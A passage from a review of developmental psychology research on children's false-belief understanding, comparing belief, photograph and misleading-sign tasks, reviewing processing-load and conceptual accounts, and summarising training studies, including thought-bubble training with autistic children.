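Another approach is to make it easier to keep following the character. Rubio-Fernández and Geurts (2013), in *How to Pass the False-Belief Task Before Your Fourth Birthday*, argue that the standard verbal task interrupts children as they track a character's perspective. The character leaves, somebody else arrives, and the question then directs attention to the object in its new place.

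Their Duplo task, named after its toy figures, avoids these interruptions. A toy girl puts bananas in one of two boxes, then steps aside and turns her back but stays in sight. The experimenter moves the bananas, so no second character enters the story. When the girl turns back, the child takes over the figure and acts out what she does next, without being asked where she will look for the bananas. In 2016, Rubio-Fernández and Geurts followed up on this last feature by examining how mentioning the object affects children's attention.

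Medical Xpress' *How to pass the false-belief task before your fourth birthday* (2012) reports that 80% of three-year-olds passed the Duplo task and 22.7% passed the Smarties task. The two tasks have little in common, however. The Duplo task involves a change of location and an acted answer, while the Smarties task involves misleading packaging and a spoken answer. A standard task about a moved object would be a better comparison.

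Priewasser, Fowles and colleagues (2020), in *Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl*, made that comparison with 73 children aged 32 to 51 months and found no difference between the two tasks. A sample of that size would very likely have shown a gap as wide as the original one. Kammermeier and Paulus (2018) had also failed to reproduce the early success. *Reliability and generalizability of an acted-out false belief task in 3-year-olds* describes another attempt, with 72 children in two laboratories, which found no advantage for the acted-out task over a standard one. It also included true-belief controls, which would identify children who walk the figure back to the first box simply because they enjoy it.

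### Reducing the load on the child

The processing-load account holds that the standard task overloads young children. To say where Mina will look for her keys, a child has to keep Mina's belief in mind, work out what the experimenter is asking, choose an answer, and resist pointing to the shelf. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) describe the possibility that a direct question about a future action uses up most of a toddler's mental resources and leaves too little for thinking about false beliefs.

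Much of the support comes from experiments in which children do not have to answer direct questions about a character's belief. *False-belief understanding in infants* (Baillargeon, Scott and He, 2010) distinguishes elicited-response tasks, in which children answer such questions, from spontaneous-response tasks, in which researchers measure behavior such as where a child looks. Children usually pass elicited-response tasks at about four but show signs of success on spontaneous-response tasks in their second year. *Early False-Belief Understanding* (Scott and Baillargeon, 2017) puts the earliest signs in the first year of life.

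Some of these early findings have not replicated consistently. Kaltefleiter (2022) reports a large replication of an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds had looked where a character with a false belief would go. The researchers tested the same 185 children at ages two, three and four and did not find the original effect at any age, although the children did look in the right place in one of the two false-belief conditions. In another well-known task, infants must work out which object a speaker means when the speaker is mistaken about where things are. Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Actions do not speak louder than words*, note that attempts to replicate it have produced mixed results.

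Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon designed the missing-apple experiment to reduce the processing demands on children while still asking them a direct question. They included practice with "where" questions to help the children produce an answer. Baillargeon told Neuroscience News, in *Young Toddlers Can Tell When Others Hold False Beliefs*, that practice helps because the question then surprises children less. The result has held up better than that of the Duplo task. In *33-month-old children succeed in a false belief task with reduced processing demands* (2019), 74% of 58 children answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two pictures.

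However, the experiment combined practice with hiding the apple's new location, and practice alone was not enough when children knew where the apple was. The successes are therefore open to the same doubt as those in other experiments that hide the object's new location.

### What the two accounts predict

The rival explanation is that children under about four lack the concept of a belief that misrepresents the world. In Josef Perner's version, which Saltmarsh sets out, a three-year-old can think about both a past situation and the present one but cannot yet grasp that someone might take the wrong one to be true now. On this conceptual-change account, a reminder should help only if it lets children answer by naming an object or an earlier situation.

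Wimmer and Hartl's (1991) variation on the Smarties task fits this prediction. The child sees that the tube contains Smarties, then watches the experimenter replace them with a pencil. Asked what they had thought was in the tube, 86% of three- and four-year-olds answered correctly, compared with 38% on the standard task. Wimmer and Hartl suggest that the children were reporting what had been in the tube, which in this version gives the right answer. That may not be the full explanation, because Saltmarsh found that even when the correct answer was a false belief, children did better with this procedure than on the standard task.

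The processing-load account predicts that memory aids and simpler questions should reveal an understanding children already have, and should help the youngest children most. The results with Saltmarsh's films support the first part of that prediction, particularly when the film stopped before the child's answer. Zelazo and Boseovski's results count against it, because most children could report their earlier words from the film and still could not say what they had thought. The unsuccessful repeats of the Duplo task also count against it, because removing several demands did not make the task easier. In the pooled data of Wellman and colleagues, making the true state less salient did not help the youngest children more than older ones.

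Neither account explains all the results. It is hard to see why stopping a film before the crucial word should help three-year-olds if they had no concept of false belief. But if they had the concept and needed only a reminder, the reminders should work more consistently. Saltmarsh describes a compromise in which children's understanding of beliefs grows gradually while their bias towards reality weakens. This is compatible with a reminder helping some children and not others, but such a flexible theory is difficult to test with a single group of children at one age.

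Alan Leslie, who favours a processing explanation, proposes one mechanism that represents what people believe and another that selects the relevant information and suppresses the obvious answer. As Saltmarsh explains, Leslie thinks three-year-olds fail questions about both beliefs and photographs because the selection mechanism is immature. Anything that makes selection easier should then help with both. Leslie thinks autistic children have trouble with the mechanism for beliefs, which is why older autistic children can pass the photograph task but fail the false-belief task.

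On that view, it is surprising that posting a picture helped autistic children to report their false beliefs. Either they struggled partly with selection or memory, or the picture let them answer without thinking about a belief. The 1998 study cannot show which explanation is right, because the autistic children in it did no worse on the standard task than the comparison groups.

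## Drawing attention to the photograph and to the believer

Leslie predicted that the same aid should help children with beliefs and photographs alike. Testing this requires asking the same children about both, and changing both kinds of question in the same way. Deborah Zaitchik ran such experiments around 1990, as did Josef Perner's group. Zaitchik found that several reasonable aids did not help with photographs, while Perner's group found one that helped a great deal with photographs but hardly at all with beliefs.

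### Rubber Duckie in the picture

Zaitchik designed the false-photograph task to test what psychologists called the copy theory. According to this theory, young children think that events copy themselves into people's minds, so they cannot understand how anyone could have a false belief. Cameras have no minds, so if the theory is right, children who fail the question about Mina should still answer correctly about the photograph of her keys.

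Zaitchik-Samet's 1989 thesis describes five experiments. Each child first took a Polaroid picture of a puppet and watched the image appear. In one of the puppet plays that followed, Bert moves Rubber Duckie from the bathtub to the bed and photographs her there. Ernie then puts her back in the bathtub. The experimenter held up the photograph with its back to the child and asked, "In the picture, where is Rubber Duckie?" In a matching play about belief, a boy leaves his marbles on his bed, and his mother puts them in the toybox while he is out of the room.

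The later experiments tried to make the photograph question easier. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Version | Age | Belief | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic task | Three | 54 | 46 |
| Basic task | Four | 89 | 67 |
| Basic task | Five | not asked | 82 |
| Reminder questions before the photograph question | Four | 94 | 72 |
| "Who" instead of "where" | Three | not asked | 25 |
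| "Who" instead of "where" | Four to five | not asked | 63 |
| Child also answers before the change | Three | 30 | 19 |
| Child also answers before the change | Four | 80 | 55 |

Photographs were no easier than beliefs in any version that included both, and they were reliably harder in the last two of those versions. The children were not guessing, since 27 of the 32 three- and four-year-olds in the basic task got both photograph plays right or both wrong.

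As reminders, the experimenter asked the children where the object was now and where it had been when the puppets took the picture. All but one of the 27 children answered both questions correctly, so forgetting cannot explain their errors about the photograph. Their score of 72% was still close to the 67% for four-year-olds without reminders.

Zaitchik-Samet also wondered whether children pay more attention to who is in a scene than to where things are. In the "who" version, Ernie photographed Bert lying on a mat, then Bert got up and Big Bird lay down in his place. When the experimenter asked who was lying on the mat in the picture, three-year-olds named Big Bird three times out of four.

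In the last version, the experimenter asked about the picture while Bert was still on the mat, in case children needed to work out what it showed before anything changed. After Big Bird had taken Bert's place, the child had to give Carl, an adult who had missed the play, the doll that was lying on the mat in the picture. Children often take a repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong, so Carl's arrival gave the experimenter a reason to ask again. Still, only one of the 18 three-year-olds handed over the right doll on both trials.

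### A machine that makes no pictures

A child might fail these tasks simply because there is too much to keep track of, with two puppets and a camera that records only one of them. Zaitchik-Samet tested this explanation with a cardboard tube blocked by a red rod. The child dropped a toy into the tube and pulled out the rod, and the toy slid into a hidden compartment. The child then replaced the rod and dropped in a second toy, which stayed at the top. Like the camera, the tube had acted on only one of the two objects.

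When asked where each toy was, three-year-olds were right 70% of the time and the older children were right every time. Another group of three-year-olds scored 84% when asked which toy was at the top or the bottom. Guessing would give about 25%. The children therefore did not lack the ability to follow what a machine does to two objects.

Zaitchik-Samet concluded that the copy theory was too narrow and that children have trouble with any representation that is supposed to match the world. On this explanation, a three-year-old knows that a photograph shows whatever was in front of the camera. But the child also assumes that photographs and beliefs are true, and cannot reason properly when one of them conflicts with obvious facts. Children must then learn separately for each kind of representation that it can fail to match the world. They would learn this earlier about beliefs, because mistakes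 about what people think have worse consequences for them.

The tube task rules out one kind of overload, but it does not show that representations are the problem. Each toy is in only one place when the experimenter asks about it, so the question has only one answer. In the camera task, Bert's mat has one occupant in the photograph and another on the stage. A child who cannot handle a question with different answers in two scenes would pass the tube task and fail the camera task, whether or not one of the scenes was a representation.

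### Looking at the back of the photograph

Zaitchik's averages also did not show whether the same children failed on photographs and on beliefs. *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, an unpublished manuscript from the 1990s by Perner, Leekam and colleagues, describes three experiments that began with this question.

The first had complete data from 66 children aged three and four. A doll called Judy wears a black dress when her friend Susan looks at her, then changes into a white one while Susan is away. In the photograph version, a camera takes the place of Susan. There was also a version without a picture, in which the experimenter introduced the camera as a machine that turned the paper inside it the same colour as a screen. The percentages of correct answers were:

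| Question | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| What colour Susan thinks Judy is | 34 | 76 |
| What colour Judy is in the picture | 37 | 56 |
| What colour the paper is | 66 | 66 |

The averages for beliefs and photographs resemble Zaitchik's, but a child's answer to one question was little help in predicting the answer to the other. Of the 37 children who were right about Susan's belief, 21 (57%) were also right about the photograph, compared with 12 of the 29 (41%) who were wrong about her belief. Among the three-year-olds alone, the two figures were 45% and 43%. The overall correlation was 0.15 (1 would mean that exactly the same children passed both questions), which was not reliably different from zero.

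The second experiment replaced photographs with drawings. A cardboard boy called Curly had a bicycle stencilled on his T-shirt. The experimenter drew Curly in this T-shirt, turned the drawing face down, then washed the bicycle off the T-shirt and stencilled on a butterfly. While trying out this task, Perner and colleagues noticed that children glanced at the back of the drawing, looked up at the experimenter or at Curly, and described Curly as he was now. So on some trials the experimenter pointed to the back of the drawing and made sure the child kept looking at it while answering. On other trials, the child could look anywhere.

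Seventeen children took part, with a median age of three years and one month. Nine were right about the drawing when they could look anywhere, and 16 when they had to look at its back. In a comparison task, the experimenter stencilled the same bicycle on the T-shirt of a second doll, Blondy, and laid him face down. Sixteen children correctly said what was on Blondy's T-shirt without any direction, and all 17 did with it. The sample was small, and the children's nursery selected bright and sociable children, which may be why such young children did so well.

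Perner and colleagues then tried the same aid on photographs and beliefs together. Their third experiment had 36 children, aged four on average, and each child did four tasks. In two of them, a doll called Mary saw a picture on Peter's T-shirt and did not see him change it. In the other two, a camera photographed a scene that then changed. The child had to look at Mary, or at the back of the photograph, in one task of each kind. The numbers of children who answered correctly were:

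| Question | Free to look anywhere | Looking at the photograph or at the believer |
|---|---|---|
| What the photograph shows | 13 | 24 |
| What the believer thinks | 10 | 12 |

Thirteen children were right about the photograph only when they had to look at it, and two were right only when they did not have to. For beliefs, only two children's results changed.

The totals for beliefs are low partly because the question was worded in two ways. Half the children heard "What does Mary think is on Peter's shirt?" and were right 53% of the time. The others heard "In Mary's head, what is on Peter's shirt?", to match the usual question about photographs, and were right 8% of the time. If they didn't understand that question, looking at Mary could hardly help, so the fair test of the aid is the results from the 18 children who heard "think". Among them, too, looking helped reliably more with the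 photograph than with the belief.

### Which scene the question is about

Perner and colleagues attribute the errors about photographs to referential confusion, or losing track of which of two scenes a question refers to. In the story about Mina, the photograph shows the keys in the drawer, but they are now on the shelf. When an experimenter asks "In the photograph, where are the keys?", the words "in the photograph" are meant to pick out the scene. A young child may think the question is about where the keys in the photograph are now, in which case "the shelf" is the right answer. Keeping the child's eyes on the back of the photograph makes the intended scene clearer without revealing what the photograph shows.

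Contrasting the photograph with another one should have the same effect, and it did in an experiment by Lewis and Freeman (1992) that Perner and colleagues report. An experimenter photographed the first puppet on the mat and later photographed the puppet that replaced it. With both photographs on the table, 71% of answers about the first photograph were correct, compared with 41% when there was only one photograph. When a character with a true belief joined the character with a false one, three-year-olds' answers about the false belief stayed at 31% correct.

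The explanation also fits a result that involves no representation. Perner and colleagues asked some children which picture they had removed from Peter's T-shirt, and 74% of the answers were correct. When the question was what had been on the T-shirt when Mary came to look or the camera clicked, only 57% were correct. Both questions have the same answer, but only one picture was ever removed, while the T-shirt had a picture on it both then and now. The question about Blondy was also easy because he had only ever had one print.

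According to one form of the copy theory, children think that photographs change along with the world. If so, looking at the photograph should not help, because a child could stare at the back of it and still expect it to show the keys on the shelf. The result is also a problem for Zaitchik-Samet's explanation, because the photograph conflicts with the room just as much while the child is looking at it. Zaitchik-Samet allowed that children might succeed if something made the conflict less noticeable, and looking away from the room might do that. But the children who looked at Mary were also looking away from Peter's new T-shirt, and they did no better. The room's visual salience is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle in both tasks.

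The pointing may also have simply given the answer away. An adult who insists that a child look at the photograph may be hinting that the answer is not what the child can see elsewhere, which leaves only one other answer. A true-photograph control would test this, but none of the three experiments had one. However, children got the same hint when they had to look at Mary, and they did not use it. *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True* (Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment in which four- to six-year-olds did better than chance on both outdated and up-to-date photographs, so children of that age, at least, do not just name the earlier location.

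Later work raises a more serious difficulty. In *Getting the Picture*, Wimmer, Robinson and colleagues (2014) put a sticker on a doll, copied it onto a picture of the doll, turned the picture over and gave the doll a different sticker. The experimenter pointed briefly at the picture and asked which sticker was on the picture. Across photographs, coloured drawings and simple sketches, three-year-olds were right between 16% and 39% of the time, and five-year-olds between 62% and 68%. The kind of picture made no reliable difference. Wimmer and colleagues think that children are still learning how a picture relates to the thing it shows. They reject a general misunderstanding of the question as the explanation because, they argue, the confusion arises only when one thing represents another.

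The memory questions about Peter's T-shirt count against that last claim, since "when the camera clicked" refers to a time rather than a picture. Memory also makes the sticker results harder to interpret. Three-year-olds were right only about a quarter of the time when asked which sticker the doll had worn first, although the question may have confused them about which time the experimenter meant.

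A second experiment by Wimmer and colleagues did not require children to remember a change. From the beginning, the doll wore a hat that was missing from the picture. Only 17% of three-year-olds correctly said no when asked whether she had a hat in the picture. However, the correct answer to the two previous questions, about her mouth and her hands, was yes, so some children may just have kept saying yes.

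### Why some aids worked and others failed

Zaitchik-Samet's aids supplied or rehearsed information that the children already had. The reminder questions showed that they knew where Rubber Duckie had been when the camera clicked, and answering early showed that they could say what was in the picture when nothing conflicted with it. If children were answering a question about the wrong scene, these aids would not help, because the children already knew the facts about the right one. The aids that worked made it clearer which scene the question was about, without supplying or rehearsing facts.

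Zaitchik-Samet considered whether children had misunderstood the question. A child asked where Rubber Duckie is in the picture might treat the picture as a map and try to point out where she is now. Asking who was on the mat was meant to prevent this, but children could still misunderstand in the way Lewis and Freeman suspected, by taking the question to be about who is now lying on the mat shown in the picture. Because the mat is the one thing the two scenes share, asking about it may even encourage the confusion. The game with Carl had a similar weakness, because the child had to pick up one of the actual dolls, which directs attention back to the stage when that is least helpful.

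Zaitchik-Samet's experimenter held up the photograph to focus the child's attention on it, and the children still failed. If referential confusion is the problem, a picture in plain view and the words "in the picture" ought to have reduced it. Perner and colleagues would presumably answer that children must keep looking at the picture while they reply. Children in Wimmer and colleagues' experiments made errors after a brief point at the picture, which is consistent with that. However, Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2007) report in *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients* that Virginia Slaughter's 1998 experimenter pointed to the face-down photograph while asking the question, and that her three- and four-year-olds did better on photographs than on beliefs. No experiment described here compares a brief point with a sustained look, so it is uncertain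 how much direction children need. Perner and colleagues suspect that unnoticed cues of this kind explain why 40% of three- to four-year-olds were right on at least two of three problems in one early study with drawings, while 84% were in another.

Making the question clearer is not enough in Mina's case. A child may understand that the experimenter is asking about Mina's view and still have to accept that she thinks the keys are in the drawer now, when they are on the shelf. With the photograph, a child who knows which scene the question is about only has to remember it. Perner and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty with beliefs to their being false, whereas a photograph is only out of date.

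A simpler explanation is that a belief cannot be seen. The back of a photograph is part of the photograph, but Mina's face is not part of her belief, so looking at her may not direct a child's attention to anything useful. Perner and colleagues find this less convincing because children's results with misleading signs, which are visible but false, seem to resemble their results with beliefs rather than photographs.

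### Equal difficulty and a shared cause

Children begin to manage the two tasks at about the same age, but this is weak evidence for a common cause because they acquire many abilities around four. If a single missing concept were the main obstacle in both tasks, the same children should fail both, but in the first experiment by Perner and colleagues they mostly did not.

Low correlations can also result from crude measurement. Suppose half the children have a concept that guarantees success on both tasks, and the rest guess between two answers on each task. Then 75% of the children pass each task, and 62.5% pass both. The correlation would be only 0.33, even though both tasks depend on the same concept. With a true correlation of that size, the observed correlation in a sample of 66 children could easily be 0.15.

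But this defence works only if children without the concept guess, and they do not. The children Zaitchik-Samet tested were mostly consistent from one photograph play to the next. In the third experiment by Perner and colleagues, at least 16 of the 18 children who heard "think" got the same result on both belief tasks. Several studies have also found low correlations. Perner and colleagues found 0.12 in their third experiment, though from only 18 children, Lewis and Freeman found 0.09, and Slaughter found no correlation. A single question can be enough to detect a relationship. Schidelko and colleagues asked only one question about a false sign and found a correlation of 0.46 between performance on belief and sign tasks. However, their 88 children ranged in age from three to six, and a wider age range tends to raise correlations.

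The same pattern appears in children who could recall their own drawings but not the beliefs behind them. In *Children's memory for drawings based on a false belief*, Robinson, Riggs and Samuel (1996) take this result as evidence that children do not have a general difficulty with representations.

These results make it unlikely that one missing concept accounts for most of the errors on both tasks, but a common cause could still make a smaller contribution. Reality bias might affect all the children about equally on both questions, which would produce no correlation between the tasks. The differences between children would then depend on other things, such as how well they follow the words "in the photograph" and whether they understand that people can be wrong.

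Apperly and colleagues found a much closer link between performance on belief tasks and photograph tasks in 11 adults with brain injuries. In the belief task, the patients watched silent videos in which a woman looks into two identical boxes, one of which contains an object. While she is away, a man swaps the boxes, and when she returns she marks the wrong one. The patient, who has never seen inside, has to work out that the object is in the other box. In the photograph task, the woman photographs the open boxes, the man swaps them, and the patient sees the photograph. Patients with a selective impairment on the belief task also did badly on the photograph task, and those who passed the first also passed the second. Some who failed both did well on control tasks with similar demands on memory and self-control.

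The patients' errors cannot have been reality bias, because they did not know where the object was. Their task also used the photograph differently. A child asked about Rubber Duckie has to say what the picture shows, and the bathtub is irrelevant. The patients could see what the picture showed and had to realise that it was now misleading about the boxes. A photograph used that way is much closer to the note on Mina's table.

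## Misleading signs and training that carries over

Psychologists adopted the photograph task to find out whether children who fail false-belief tasks have trouble with minds in particular. If a child can answer about the photograph but not about Mina, and the questions differ only in that one concerns a mind, then the child's difficulty must be with minds. Perner and Leekam (2008), in *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false*, reject this reasoning because the questions also differ in another way. They think misleading signs are a better comparison.

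### Outdated or false

The photograph still correctly shows where Mina's keys were when it was taken, but the note and Mina's belief are wrong about where they are now. Iao (2010) explains in *Children's Understanding of False Representations* that a child can answer about the photograph just by knowing that a picture matches the scene that was in front of the camera. To answer about the note or Mina's belief, the child has to separate what the representation is about (where the keys are now) from what it presents as true (that they are in the drawer).

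Parkin devised a task of this kind in 1994. A sign points along a road that runs behind a house, where an ice-cream van is parked. The van then drives to a church on another road, but the driver forgets to change the sign. The experimenter asks where the sign shows the van is.

In the early 1990s, several research groups, including Leekam and Perner, reported that autistic children tend to pass photograph tasks but fail belief tasks. Many psychologists concluded that autism specifically impairs the understanding of minds, but this does not follow if the photograph task is easier because nothing in it is false.

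One objection is that people put up signs to inform others, so a child might interpret a sign by thinking about what somebody meant. Bowler, Briskman and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding the Mind or Predicting Signal-Dependent Action*, reduced this problem by asking children to predict where a driverless train would go when it followed a true or false signal. Iao and Leekam (2014), in *Non-Specificity and Theory of Mind*, used an electric signpost. They compare the signpost to a clock after a power cut, which people can recognise as wrong without thinking about whoever caused the cut.

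Another objection comes from adults' response times. Cohen and German (2010) showed adults videos of a woman who saw where an object was and drew an arrow to it. She then left, and a man sometimes moved the object. Viewers judged statements about what the woman thought faster than statements about what the arrow showed, which Cohen and German took as evidence of a mental mechanism specialised for beliefs. But the viewers never saw the arrow, and Iao points out that they may have had to work out what the woman believed before they could tell where it pointed.

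The distinction also depends on how people use a representation. A note that read "keys in drawer at nine o'clock" would remain true, just like the photograph. But the photograph that Apperly and colleagues showed their brain-injured patients worked much like a sign, because it was a clue to an object's current location. Iao and Leekam argue that even such a photograph is only out of date.

### How closely the tasks are related

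Young children make mistakes about signs even when the answer is in front of them. Iao showed 28 children familiar containers with surprising contents, such as a Coca-Cola bottle with a toothbrush inside. With the bottle closed again, the experimenter asked, "What does the label on the bottle show that is inside?" In a matching belief task, the children had to say what a sleeping doll would think was in a plaster box that actually held a book. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

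| Age | What the label shows | What the doll will think |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years 4 months to 4 years 5 months | 21 | 19 |
| 4 years 6 months to 5 years 2 months | 79 | 74 |

The younger children did worse than chance with the label in plain view. The wording may partly explain this, since a child who followed only the end of the question would answer "a toothbrush". But the question about the doll is not much simpler, and children's scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.66. Iao did not adjust this figure for age, and some correlation is inevitable when older children do better on both tasks.

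Leekam, Perner and colleagues (*False signs and the non-specificity of theory of mind*, 2008) compared preschool children's understanding of signs, beliefs and photographs. As Iao recounts, the children found signs and beliefs about equally hard. Belief scores were more closely related to sign scores than to photograph scores, even after adjustment for age and performance on the third task. The weak correlation between photograph and belief scores disappeared after adjustment for age. It made no difference whether an object changed location or the experimenter swapped the contents of two labelled tins, one of cakes and one of biscuits.

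Sabbagh, Moses and Shiverick (2006) found a similar but weaker pattern. In one of their sign tasks, a cat jumps out of a box with a picture of a cat on it, and a frog jumps in. After adjusting for age, they found a marginally significant correlation between the belief and sign tasks, and no significant correlation between the belief and photograph tasks. In the earlier studies that Iao cites, correlations between belief tasks and sign or signal tasks range from 0.50 to 0.88.

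Iao and Leekam wanted to know whether the language of the questions explained these correlations. "Where does she think it is?" and "Where does the sign show it is?" both contain one clause inside another, while "Where is it in the picture?" does not. So they used videos that required very little language. In the sign version, a woman plugs in an electric signpost behind a screen and sets down two boxes, one of which contains a block. The child hears a noise that means the signpost is turning towards the block. The woman then unplugs it, swaps the boxes and briefly removes the screen. The signpost now points to the wrong box, so the child should look for the block in the other one. The belief and photograph versions were the ones Apperly and colleagues had used with their patients.

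Forty children aged three to six saw all three versions. The correlations between their scores were:

| Tasks | Adjusted for vocabulary | Adjusted for vocabulary and the third task |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and sign | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Belief and photograph | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Photograph and sign | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Iao and Leekam emphasise that only the correlation between beliefs and photographs lost its statistical significance after both adjustments. But in a sample of 40, the gap between 0.52 and 0.26 could easily be due to chance, and they report no test of it. The remaining correlation between photographs and signs is also hard to explain if falseness is all that connects the tasks. Photographs were much more closely related to beliefs in this study than in the studies that simply asked children what a photograph showed, perhaps because the children had to use the photograph as a clue to the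 present.

These videos also hid the block's location from the child. In the comparison versions, the child watched the block move and was then asked what the woman thought or what the sign showed. Among 26 children aged three to seven, hiding the location did not improve scores for beliefs or signs. However, hiding it also meant that the children had to find the block by rejecting the box that the woman or the sign indicated, which may have cancelled out any benefit of not knowing where it was.

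### Executive function

Executive function, a set of abilities such as holding information in mind and resisting an obvious response, could be what links beliefs with signs. Sabbagh and colleagues measured it with the bear/dragon task, in which children must follow a bear puppet's instructions and ignore a dragon's. Children who did well on this task tended to do well on beliefs and signs, but not on photographs.

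This fits an account that Fizke and colleagues (2014) describe, in which children need executive function only for representations that are supposed to match the facts. Mina's belief and the note are supposed to be right about where the keys are now, so a child must resist correcting them, but nobody expects an old photograph to be up to date. Rakoczy (2010) found evidence against this account. In two studies with 80 and 54 children, executive function was also related to understanding that two people can have incompatible desires. The account predicts no such relationship, because a desire is not supposed to match the facts.

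Iao and Leekam included control videos with similar demands on memory and self-control but no false representation. Children did better on these than on the main tasks, so such demands cannot fully explain their failures. However, the memory controls for beliefs and signs were harder than those for photographs, though the difference for signs fell just short of significance. The closer relationship between beliefs and signs might therefore partly reflect greater memory demands.

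Correlations alone do not show that executive function affects children's answers, so Powell and Carey (2017), in *Executive function depletion in children and its impact on theory of mind*, tried to show the effect by taxing children's self-control. In one method, children waited alone for five minutes with a closed box of toys they had agreed not to open. Children whose self-control had been taxed did worse at predicting and explaining what someone with a false belief would do. Powell and Carey acknowledge that a large replication project did not find such an effect in adults. They also note that Chinese preschoolers do better than American ones on executive function tasks but no better on false-belief tasks. Executive function may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer.

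Executive function is also hard to train. *Effectiveness of executive function interventions*, a review of research up to January 2025, pools 17 randomised trials with children aged three to six. Training improved their ability to resist an obvious response by only 0.10 standard deviations and their memory for verbal information by 0.13. Powell and Carey cite an earlier study, Kloo and Perner (2003), in which executive training improved performance on belief tasks, but gains as small as those in the review leave little to carry over to beliefs or signs.

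### Autistic children and signs

If autistic children have trouble with false representations in general, they should struggle with misleading signs as well as false beliefs. Bowler and colleagues found that autistic children performed similarly on the two kinds of task and that their scores were closely related, even though the train in the sign task had no driver who could hold a belief.

Iao and Leekam compared 18 autistic children, almost nine years old on average, with 18 younger typically developing children who had similar vocabularies. The autistic children did no better than chance on beliefs or signs but better than chance on photographs. They did worse than the other group on beliefs and signs, but the groups did not reliably differ on photographs. Both groups did equally well on the control videos, so differences in memory or self-control are unlikely to explain the gap on beliefs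 and signs.

The evidence that signs resemble beliefs more than photographs in these tasks is weaker than this pattern suggests. Across both groups, scores for signs did not differ reliably from those for beliefs or photographs, and the difference between the groups did not vary reliably by task. Autistic children also failed a photograph task by Russell, Saltmarsh and Hill (1999), in which the camera photographed a screen instead of a person or object. So the contrast between photographs and beliefs does not establish that autistic children have a problem specific to understanding minds, but the sign results do not rule one out.

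### Training on pictures, signs and beliefs

If children understand beliefs and signs through the same concept, teaching them about one should help with the other. Slaughter (1998) tested this with children who had failed a false-belief task. One group practised with beliefs, another with photographs and drawings, and a third with number conservation (judging whether spreading out a row of objects changes how many there are). The children had two sessions a week apart, and the experimenter corrected their mistakes. Iao reports that belief training improved later answers about beliefs, but that compared with the number group, children trained on beliefs did no better on the picture task and children trained on pictures did no better on the belief task.

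In *Further Evidence for Nonspecificity of Theory of Mind in Preschoolers*, Iao, Leekam and colleagues (2011) used the same design with signs in place of pictures. They screened 166 children. The 57 who completed the study had failed both questions about false beliefs, and were divided into three groups of 19. The sign group saw two boxes, with an arrow pointing to the one that contained sweets. The experimenter moved the sweets to the other box and asked where the arrow showed they were. The belief group heard a similar story about a doll called Maxi, and the control group practised number conservation.

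About a week after the second session, the children took tests about containers with surprising contents. These differed from the training stories about moved objects, so the children could not simply repeat the answers they had practised. Iao's thesis gives the numbers who answered correctly, out of 19:

| Training | What the label shows | What the child thought at first | What the doll will think |
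|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Beliefs | 12 | 5 | 11 |
| Number | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Belief training clearly helped with labels, as 12 children in that group answered correctly, compared with three in the number group. The evidence that sign training helped with beliefs is much weaker. It produced no reliable advantage over number training on either belief question. Iao still sees some transfer, because the sign group improved reliably from the initial test on the question about their own earlier belief. But every child in the study had failed the initial test, so scores could only go up, and four children in the number group also improved.

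The children who improved might have learned a habit of giving the first answer instead of a general concept of representation. In training, the right answer about the arrow or Maxi was always the box where the sweets had been at first. In the later tests, it was always what the child had first expected to find in the container. Iao describes no control items with a correct sign or a true belief, which would have revealed such a habit. But either the habit or the concept should also have helped the belief group to report their own earlier beliefs, and only five did so, compared with four in the number group. In a study by Appleton and Reddy (1996), similar training improved answers about both the child's own belief and somebody else's. Iao suggests that Appleton and Reddy's question about the child's own belief was slightly easier because the surprising object was still out of its container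 when they asked it.

The results conflict with Slaughter's less than they seem to. Neither study found that practising with pictures or signs reliably improved answers about beliefs more than number training did. The studies differ only on whether belief training carries over to other representations. Perner and Leekam's distinction would explain why belief training helped with labels but not with photographs.

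Other explanations are possible. Slaughter's groups were about half the size of Iao and colleagues', so the study could have missed a real improvement. Slaughter had also found in an earlier experiment that too few children failed both the belief and photograph tasks for a study to include only those children. Many of the trained children may therefore have been good at photographs already, with little room to improve. Iao and colleagues also changed the training as well as the comparison, using moved objects where Slaughter had used misleading ones. Testing the same belief-trained children on both photographs and signs would help to separate these explanations.

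### Teaching with thought bubbles

In 1996, Swettenham trained autistic children on a computer version of the Sally and Anne story. They learned to answer correctly and could do the same with dolls, but failed other belief tasks. Swettenham suspected that they had learned to choose whichever container did not hold the ball. Later studies used autistic children's relative strength with pictures to teach them about beliefs, with experimenters slotting photographs into a doll's head to represent its thoughts. In *Teaching theory of mind by highlighting intention*, McGregor, Whiten and Blackburn combined pictures in the head with an emphasis on what characters intended, because children had generalised little from earlier training.

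Wellman, Baron-Cohen and colleagues (2002), in *Thought-bubbles help children with autism acquire an alternative to a theory of mind*, replaced the photographs with cartoon thought bubbles. A cardboard Sally looks at a ball and gets a bubble showing a ball. She takes the bubble with her when she leaves the room, and its picture stays the same when somebody replaces the ball. Later lessons involve objects that move between a box and a basket, and the final stage removes the bubbles.

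Ten autistic children aged between five and 17 took the same tests before and after up to eight sessions. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sally and Anne, as used in training | 30 | 80 |
| A marble moved by a toy bear | 25 | 80 |
| A container with surprising contents | 40 | 80 |
| Which of two dolls knows what is in a box | 20 | 60 |

The gains on the last two tests fell just short of significance. The improvement on the last test is still encouraging, because learning to choose the container without the object would not help a child decide which doll knows what is in the box. In an earlier study with seven boys, six passed the test with the bears after training, but the same two boys passed the surprising-contents test before and after. Transfer to new characters and objects is therefore clearer than transfer to a new kind of problem.

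However, neither study had an untrained comparison group. Two of the ten children never reached the lessons in which an object changes or moves, but still improved on some of the tests. Familiarity with the tests or the extra attention may therefore explain part of the gains. *Advancing Future Social Capabilities*, a meta-analysis presented in April 2026, covers 15 randomised trials of such training with autistic children and adolescents.

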